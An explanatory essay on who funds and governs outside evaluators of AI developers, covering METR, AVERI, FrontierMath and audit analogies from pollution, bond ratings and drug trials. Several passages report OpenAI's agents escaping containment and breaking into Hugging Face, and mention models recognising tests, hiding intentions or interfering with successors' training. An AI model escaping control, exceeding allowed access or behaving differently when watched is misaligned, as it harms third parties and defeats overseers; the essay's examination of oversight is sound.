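# Funding and Governing Independent Scrutiny of AI Developers

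## Who examines AI developers from outside, and who pays?

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They test their own models before release, choose the tests, write up the results and profit from the release. A small group of outside organisations therefore tests the models again, checks the companies' claims, or criticises the companies in public. Most of the outside testers are nonprofits, and nobody has settled who should pay for their work. Anthropic conceded in a September 2026 post, quoted by CNBC (2026), that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation".

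The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate by Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes laws on independent verification of AI. Governments also do some of the testing themselves, on a larger scale. The UK AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The same paper places all the specialised private bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom.

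### Evaluators, auditors and watchdogs

An evaluator tests a developer's models or assesses its safety practices. The best-known example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff. In a typical evaluation, researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, and others test for bad behaviour such as lying.

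METR writes reports on AI models and their developers. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments going back to those of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and marks each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". In early 2025 METR worked with OpenAI on GPT-4.5, and it tested two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's help. More recently, METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports and, in August 2026, published an investigation of how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

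Developers use the word "external" for work that carries quite different weight. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists independent evaluations of major risks, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and probing by subject experts who then give OpenAI structured input. In the last case, the experts supply evidence and OpenAI draws the conclusion. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association, similarly presents outside assessment in general as a way to confirm a company's claims and supplement its expertise "where appropriate".

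An auditor checks a developer's claims and conduct against a stated standard and gives a formal opinion. If an evaluator finds that a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, an auditor would report whether the company then did what its safety policy requires. The main example is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), though much of its work so far is groundwork for audits. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI defines four levels of assurance in its founding framework and argues that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information. AVERI has since run a pilot with Google DeepMind in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. This matters because a developer that knows the prompts can prepare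 a model for them.

A watchdog monitors developers and criticises them publicly, usually without their cooperation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an index that compares companies' safety practices and makes recommendations to each. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework but recommends reversing a change in the latest version of the company's scaling policy. Across the industry, the index finds that safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, clear decision authority and independent audits. Watchdogs also examine the conditions under which outside testers work. The institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), for example, records Anthropic's statement that these testers use a connection on which it stores none of their content.

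These roles overlap. METR needed no more cooperation from DeepSeek to test its models than a watchdog needs to write a report, and academics and government agencies also evaluate models.

### Where the money comes from

Until the summer of 2026, mainly specialists paid attention to how this work was funded. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their containment and broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in two METR employees and one other outside researcher to help investigate. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company with nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised the same. By the end of the month, six large technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz,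 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo alone is to work inside OpenAI for four months. Groups that had mostly run short tests before a release were now being asked for long, staff-heavy engagements at several companies at once. The companies had promised these engagements before anyone had agreed on how to pay for them.

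The simplest arrangement is for developers to pay for the scrutiny themselves. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. CNBC reports that Anthropic justified paying directly by citing the urgency of the work, and that it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

Most of the nonprofits depend on philanthropy. METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures trends in AI and builds tests for models, relies mainly on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in general support in October 2026. Donors sometimes pay for work that a public regulator needs. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable giving, granted $200,000 to Apart Research for a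 team that produces measures of AI manipulation for the European Union's AI Office, and it funds evaluations by the nonprofit FAR.AI for the same office.

Governments can also hire outsiders. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes tests developed by a government itself, by a government with a contractor, by third parties on grants, and by the AI companies. In an early case of collaboration between government and a commercial firm, Scale AI and the US government's AI Safety Institute agreed in February 2025 to develop methods jointly, with Scale offering the testing to developers. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that this spares the government the cost of building its own testing infrastructure. The announcement names no fee, so the agreement is better evidence that the government shared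 the work with a firm than that it paid for scrutiny.

Private investment is the newest source of funding. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to roughly 30 that year. Investors want a return, so the company will eventually need paying customers. If those customers are mainly AI developers, it will end up depending on developers' fees.

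Commercial evaluators range from start-ups such as Vals AI to Accenture, for which evaluation is one service among many. Press descriptions leave it unclear whether Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who build them, is one of them. CNBC places it among small groups that "mostly operate as nonprofits", while ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* calls all four of OpenAI's assessors companies, including METR, which is a nonprofit. Legal form matters because a for-profit evaluator can have shareholders, and a developer or its investors could be among them.

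In-kind support is help other than money, such as free use of a model, computing credits, office space or privileged access. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. Such support can be worth a lot. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some security tests are becoming prohibitively expensive as they use more computing power, and one of Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants to Epoch AI was $600,000 for computing alone. The donor of access also sets its limits. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection with a cap on use, and reach the cap before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Even a well-funded evaluator can lack the access it needs, because only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

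### The funders behind 519 evaluations

The examples above do not show how much of the testing each source supports. The best attempt at a count is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It uses system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. These often mention the results of safety tests, although NPR notes that they can give little detail about how testers reached those results.

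The study matched every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out, and each organisation to its funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 mapped evaluations internally. Others did the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some developers fund an organisation that helps evaluate their models.

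The study also found that the money comes from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some funders would recur by chance in a field this small, but the concentration was significantly higher than random allocation would produce. The finding doesn't show whether any funder influenced a result, since a few donors might dominate simply because few others were willing to pay.

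The 519 evaluations are the ones that developers chose to cite in their system cards. Such a sample will tend to miss work like METR's unassisted tests of DeepSeek, along with nearly everything a watchdog produces. The 68% therefore describes what companies report when they release a model, and the outside share of all testing may well be higher. The count also gives a quick check the same weight as a month of work.

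The other limit is that the researchers could map only the funding ties that evaluators and funders disclose, and it is hard to tell which way the gaps bias the result. Epoch AI lists only donations of $70,000 or more, and a map based on such lists will leave out small donors and make funding look more concentrated than it is. Undisclosed gifts from a large funder, or gifts passed through another charity, would make it look less concentrated. Free computing and employees' shareholdings may not appear in a list of grants. The finding that some developers fund their own examiners is more reliable, because fuller disclosure could only reveal more such cases.

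*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) found much more uneven coverage of bias, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices than of general capabilities. Its conference version draws on 186 reports by developers and 248 evaluations by outside researchers. A developer can therefore publish a long list of test results and still report little or nothing about some of the effects its model has on people. Funders' priorities may explain part of the gap, but counting evaluations cannot establish that.

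### Four kinds of independence

Calling an evaluator "independent" can mean at least four things, and an organisation can have one without the others. Two documents from autumn 2026 indicate what the field expects. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, many of them evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a developer's criteria: evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

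An evaluator is financially independent if its income would survive an unwelcome finding. The open letter rules out both payment that depends on results and other significant business with the developer. Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition because it also works with Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict. Fees can cause difficulty even without corruption. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how an evaluator can come to rely on regular contracts from one company, and both sides know without any threat that it could lose them. As a remedy, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal for licensed verification bodies, sets out the principle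 that those who pay for evaluations do not control them.

An evaluator has operational independence when it can get the models, data, time and conversations it needs without the developer steering the work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

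OpenAI's November agreements offer much more. ITPro quotes the company as promising source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Some of those grounds are reasonable, and the open letter allows exceptions for sensitive data about customers and other third parties, but OpenAI's control over which employees Apollo speaks to is harder to defend.

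The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that relying on a developer's money limits what an evaluator will criticise, while relying on its access limits what the evaluator can do. But relying on access also seems to limit criticism, because a developer that can refuse access next time can influence what an evaluator publishes now, even if it doesn't fund the evaluator. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies.

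Editorial independence depends on the right to publish. The open letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and for developers to have only a limited time to make redactions, for purposes such as security, privacy or protecting intellectual property. Practice varies even among evaluators working inside developers. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic. Goodfire, which will analyse OpenAI's models during training, will also publish, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Its work may be useful engineering help, but the public should probably give it less weight as a check on the company.

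Personal independence concerns individual staff members' shares, friendships, former employers and likely next jobs. Evaluation organisations recruit from AI companies because the skills are there, and Koivula and Tlaie note that these recruits usually cannot sell their shares for some time. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff of AI companies, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of such companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths professionally. If he is right, a rule against all such ties would leave very few qualified testers, but evaluation organisations can still disclose the ties and keep the most conflicted people off a project.

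## Does it matter who pays the examiner?

Most proposals for funding AI evaluators assume that examiners are more lenient with companies that pay them. The best evidence for this comes from outside AI, in pollution audits, bond ratings and drug trials.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest study is a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm that the plant chooses and pays. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to both the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

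In practice, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred from this gap that auditors often skipped some of the measurements (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

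The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They drew about half of these plants by lot and changed several things for them at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, raised for the study, at a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered real measurements and left a small profit.
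- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the plants that had stayed in the ordinary system. Auditors in that system had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

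Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that neither chose nor paid them. The result is therefore hard to explain by more honest firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, though, as auditors still put 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

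The plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The pollution result is less certain than the result on reporting, since a few very dirty plants in the ordinary system account for part of it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

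The experiment can't show how much of this effect came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system got all the changes together. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that some would do little alone. If a central pool paid but plants still chose their auditors, plants could keep looking for lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could take the extra money without doing better work.

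Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest that checking mattered in its own right. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began but the payer stayed the same. Auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked also became more accurate at ordinary plants, which still chose and paid them. Neither comparison was randomised, so I would not give them much weight, but they are some evidence that the source of the money is not the whole problem.

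### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between the two dates to compare both agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978.

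When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which cut the interest on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is the study's most persuasive evidence, because a general change in S&P's methods should have raised the ratings of other bonds too.

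The study's main weakness is that it covers one switch by one agency, at a date the agency chose. The higher ratings also weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too harsh before. A later paper, *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann 2011), helps with this second problem by comparing ratings with defaults. It found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. If the agencies had merely learned good news about their long-standing clients, those clients should have defaulted less.

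Some analysts still prefer the system in which issuers pay. The Progressive Policy Institute argues that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and points out that even around the 2008 financial crisis, lower-rated mortgage securities defaulted more often than higher-rated ones. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too generously.

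The better argument for issuer payment is that other payers have their own interests too. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules make it costly for some investors to hold low-rated bonds, so an investor who wants a high yield can benefit from an inflated rating. If someone other than the examined company pays, the examiner has a reason to satisfy that payer instead, who may not want accuracy either.

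### Sponsored trials of drugs and devices

Medicine has far more data, though no experiment like Gujarat's. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and four colleagues, examined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review found that sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The first ratio implies that if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies reported that the product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

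More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. However, heavily cited trials are an unusual sample, and positive results may attract more citations whoever funds the trial.

All of these comparisons are limited because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. Companies may pay for trials of products that already look promising, while public funders test more doubtful ones. Sponsored trials would then have better results even if everyone ran them honestly. The Cochrane reviewers rated the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low, and they had only four papers on harms, too few to tell. They nevertheless attribute the difference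 to an industry bias. They also found that the written conclusions of sponsored studies matched the studies' own results less often. This supports their explanation better than the headline numbers do, because a promising product can explain good results but not conclusions that go beyond them.

### How payment affects a finding

The simplest way payment can bias examiners is by making them afraid of losing a client, a fear that rating agencies and AI evaluators share. Mählmann found that firms with more reason to pressure their rating agency got larger rating benefits. Compulsory rotation of examiners, a common remedy, does not remove the fear. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same plant, but an auditor known for leniency could expect work from other plants.

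Companies can also choose lenient examiners, which would bias findings even if every examiner were honest. If ten examiners differ in how strictly they read ambiguous evidence and companies hire the three most lenient, those three will grow and the others will shrink. In Gujarat, competition for clients also drove prices below the cost of doing the work, because a plant that wants a certificate has little reason to pay for careful measurement.

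In medicine, funding bias probably comes more from the choice of questions than from false data. The Cochrane reviewers found that sponsored studies were no worse than others by the usual measures of quality, and were better at blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. The bias must therefore come from something that standard checks of method miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists the possible sources the reviewers suggested, including how sponsors frame the question and design the study. For example, a company can test its drug against a weak alternative and report the result accurately. An AI developer could similarly commission thorough tests of the risks it has already dealt with.

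Finally, a sponsor can leave unwelcome results unpublished, or publish them with a flattering summary, even when the examiner has done everything right. The publication rights that evaluators ask for address this problem directly, but they don't help with questions the sponsor never asked.

Some psychologists think auditors cannot stay impartial once they become closely involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are encouraging on this point, because audit firms that had been filing false reports began reporting much more accurately within two years of working under different incentives.

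### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented AI case involves FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to measure what models can do. An investor, Nat Friedman, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

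The public learned about this in stages. Epoch did not name OpenAI when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, or in the first four versions of its paper. It thanked OpenAI for its support in the fifth version, published on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 25% on the benchmark. Even then, Epoch did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the omission and reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

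Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied there that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access. Epoch later said something slightly different, that it needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but was always free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both accounts can be true if the contract protected only OpenAI's name. In that case Epoch could have told every contributor about the sponsorship, which was the most important fact, but by its own account it told only some of them.

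This exchange contains no evidence that OpenAI cheated. Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and OpenAI has denied using them to guide the development of o3. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until the set-aside problems were ready. So when OpenAI published the score, Epoch could not independently confirm it, even though it had built the test.

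Even a developer that keeps its promise not to train on the problems can also benefit from holding the questions and answers. It can test dozens of experimental models against them and keep whichever changes raise the score, which its competitors can't do. Several people on LessWrong thought this mattered more than the money. Others considered the late disclosure fairly minor, or thought that the public gained more from a good benchmark than it lost from OpenAI's head start. They have a point, since Epoch had looked for other funders before it accepted OpenAI's offer, and the alternative may have been a smaller benchmark or none.

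Epoch AI responded by contacting contributors individually and promising to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start in future. It has continued to work for OpenAI and lists two further projects from 2026, a check of the FrontierMath data and a tool for verifying solutions to open problems. It says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes. Its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has also paid for improvements to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* includes the notice about OpenAI's funding and exclusive access alongside the description of the test.

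The same page reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch deserves credit for publishing such an embarrassing number. But publishing it is a weak test of Epoch's independence from OpenAI, because a strong model loses marks when the answer key is wrong, so a developer would usually be glad to see the key corrected.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath bought it ownership, early access and several weeks of silence about its role. These made a result harder for anyone else to check, but they don't make FrontierMath an example of a payer changing a result.

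### How far the evidence carries over to AI

AI developers can do most of what the Gujarat plants did. They choose their evaluators, agree on the scope of the work and decide whether to invite them back. Evaluators probably have more reason to fear losing a client than the Gujarat auditors did, because there are so few developers. A Gujarat audit team could take on 15 plants a year and survive the loss of one, while an evaluator with contracts at two or three developers could lose a third or half of its fees if one left.

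On the other hand, when there are only a few examiners, each has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can improve audits even when clients do the hiring, but add that in the United States it hasn't been enough without oversight. They also suggest that auditors who need time to learn a client's business should stay longer than a year. That would suit AI, where an evaluator may need weeks just to understand a developer's systems, but a long stay also gives the evaluator and developer time to become comfortable with each other.

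Measurement is a harder problem. In Gujarat the law set a limit, everyone used the same instruments, and a second team could measure the same chimney within days. Bond ratings can eventually be checked against actual defaults. An AI evaluator may have to judge whether a model would hide its intentions, or whether a company's safeguards are good enough, and no instrument gives the right answer. A model may also do badly on a test of dangerous skills either because it lacks them or because the evaluator did not try hard enough to bring them out, and it can be impossible to tell whether the evaluator was lenient or just short of time. Even in mathematics, where answers are supposed to be right or wrong, Epoch needed more than a year to find and correct the errors in its own benchmark.

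This limits which parts of the Gujarat package could work. A second team can rerun a well-defined test on the same version of a model, so re-checks are realistic for questions such as whether a model can complete a particular cyberattack. Paying evaluators for accuracy is much riskier. Where nobody knows the correct answer, "accuracy" would in practice mean agreement with the second team, and evaluators would learn to predict the consensus. Assignment by lot needs no measure of accuracy, so in principle it is easier to transfer.

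Honest reports also changed the plants' behaviour in Gujarat because a regulator was ready to punish the worst offenders. An evaluator whose report leads to no penalty might tell the truth and see the developer release the model anyway.

None of these studies shows how large the bias is in AI evaluation. The bond study found a shift of a fifth of a category and the Gujarat study found widespread fabrication, and I see no good reason to expect AI evaluation to match either. The studies do offer some guidance on reading developer-funded reports. A finding the developer would have preferred not to see deserves more trust than a reassuring one, because the evaluator had something to lose by publishing it. When a report is reassuring, it helps to know who chose the evaluator and the questions, and whether anyone else could repeat the tests.

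## How independent is an evaluator that refuses developers' money?

METR takes no fees from the companies it examines, and its finances now look fairly independent of them. It is less independent in access and publication, because Anthropic and OpenAI decide what its staff can see and can cut parts of what they write.

### METR's donors and the gifts it refuses

Almost all of METR's income comes from donations. Its first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding collective based at the nonprofit TED. The project raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, and METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* puts its share at about $17 million. METR's current list of donors includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street,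 several pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute. A contract with the European Union's AI Office brings in a small part of its income. Having this many donors should make it easier for METR to survive losing any one of them, but the list gives no amounts, so one or two may still provide most of the money.

METR's *Updates* dates the $71 million in new commitments to the six months before 14 August 2026. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR's tax filing reports for 2024. METR has clearly grown a lot, but the two figures measure different things, because donors may pay a commitment over several years and the filing covers only one. METR's share of the Audacious grant was larger than all the contributions it recorded for 2024, so part of that grant presumably counted towards later years.

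METR needs a lot of money because it hires people who could otherwise work for developers. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies. As those companies raise their pay, an evaluator that refuses their fees needs donors who can afford similar raises.

METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In 2025, when its founder, Beth Barnes, was raising money, METR was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. That was a high limit for money from the staff of companies it was assessing. METR tightened the rule sometime between then and late 2026. The new rule still applies only to employees, so a donor can own shares in a developer without breaking it.

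Unlike METR, AVERI accepts money from employees of leading AI companies. They gave some of the $7.5 million it had raised by its launch, out of a planned $13 million, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage, AVERI's founder, said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, and employees who pay for scrutiny of their own employer may be taking a risk. But employees often hold shares too, and outsiders can't check their motives. Under its rule, METR doesn't have to judge those motives.

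AVERI's other donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer. Brundage expects insurers to push developers towards audits, so this donor may have a commercial interest in the audits AVERI promotes. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI, a small example of how the same funders recur across the field.

### What developers still provide

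METR uses developers' free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Several companies have given it continuing free access even when it wasn't evaluating their models. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably pay for much of its use of publicly available models, but it would still depend on developers for unreleased models and internal records.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that also evaluates models, accepts similar help. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the lab nor its staff will take payment for the six-week project, but OpenAI will pay for the computing and provide devices, infrastructure and temporary office space. This is hard to avoid when the work has to happen on OpenAI's own systems, but it means OpenAI supplies nearly everything for the assessment except the evaluators' salaries.

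The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how little independent funding can do to make up for limited access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for it. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers initially had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers still learned a lot about the attack, but even with more money, METR could not simply have bought more days inside OpenAI.

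Personal ties are also hard to remove with money. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in each company assessment. It has disclosed such conflicts, namely the shared research centre and close relationships with developers' employees. Disclosure lets readers discount a report that looks too generous, but they have no good way to judge by how much.

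Developers worry about evaluators' ties for a different reason, because they fear that evaluators' staff working in their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, as Reuters reported in October 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR must also show that it can keep information secure. In August it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they got no sensitive information.

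To protect what developers share, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. The policy covers METR's relationships with developers and its funding as well as technical secrets. Some secrecy is reasonable in exchange for access to unreleased models, but it may leave METR unable to disclose facts about its dealings with developers that would help readers judge its independence.

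### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Evaluators used to do much of their testing on a nearly finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, and some of the worst risks could appear then, such as the model interfering with the training of its successor. The danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't examine by questioning the model. Finally, models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

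This is the argument for embedding evaluators inside developers. Amodei promised to do so in an essay on 12 September 2026, in which he also called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could catch up. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators would observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Altman made a matching promise of "employee-like access".

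The promises did not settle who would control the results. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Someone familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR published its own requests, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and transparency about redactions and limits on access.

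Anthropic announced its terms the next day. According to Reuters, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions within narrow limits, and METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

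These rights belong to the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio is in the lowest and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after that review.

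Anthropic can reasonably give a new evaluator less access at first. A probation period in which Anthropic must approve publication is harder to justify, because the evaluator has a reason to be agreeable while Anthropic is deciding whether to promote it. Anthropic could limit what a new evaluator sees but let it publish from the start.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates AI research in an Anthropic risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support the section's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the wording and level of detail of the questions, and noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such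 surveys. It also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before full automation.

This is good evidence of editorial independence, because Anthropic would presumably have preferred a different verdict. METR also kept its access, and by mid-August Anthropic was giving it internal data for a much deeper investigation. Anthropic had started planning that investigation earlier in the year, but could have cancelled it if it had wanted to punish METR. Still, we can't conclude from one case that developers never punish criticism.

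The review also shows how much METR relied on Anthropic for evidence. Anthropic's report drew on unpublished results from internal tests, monitoring and surveys. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. For its October 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, all supplied by Anthropic. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on material from Anthropic, which helps readers see where they have to trust it.

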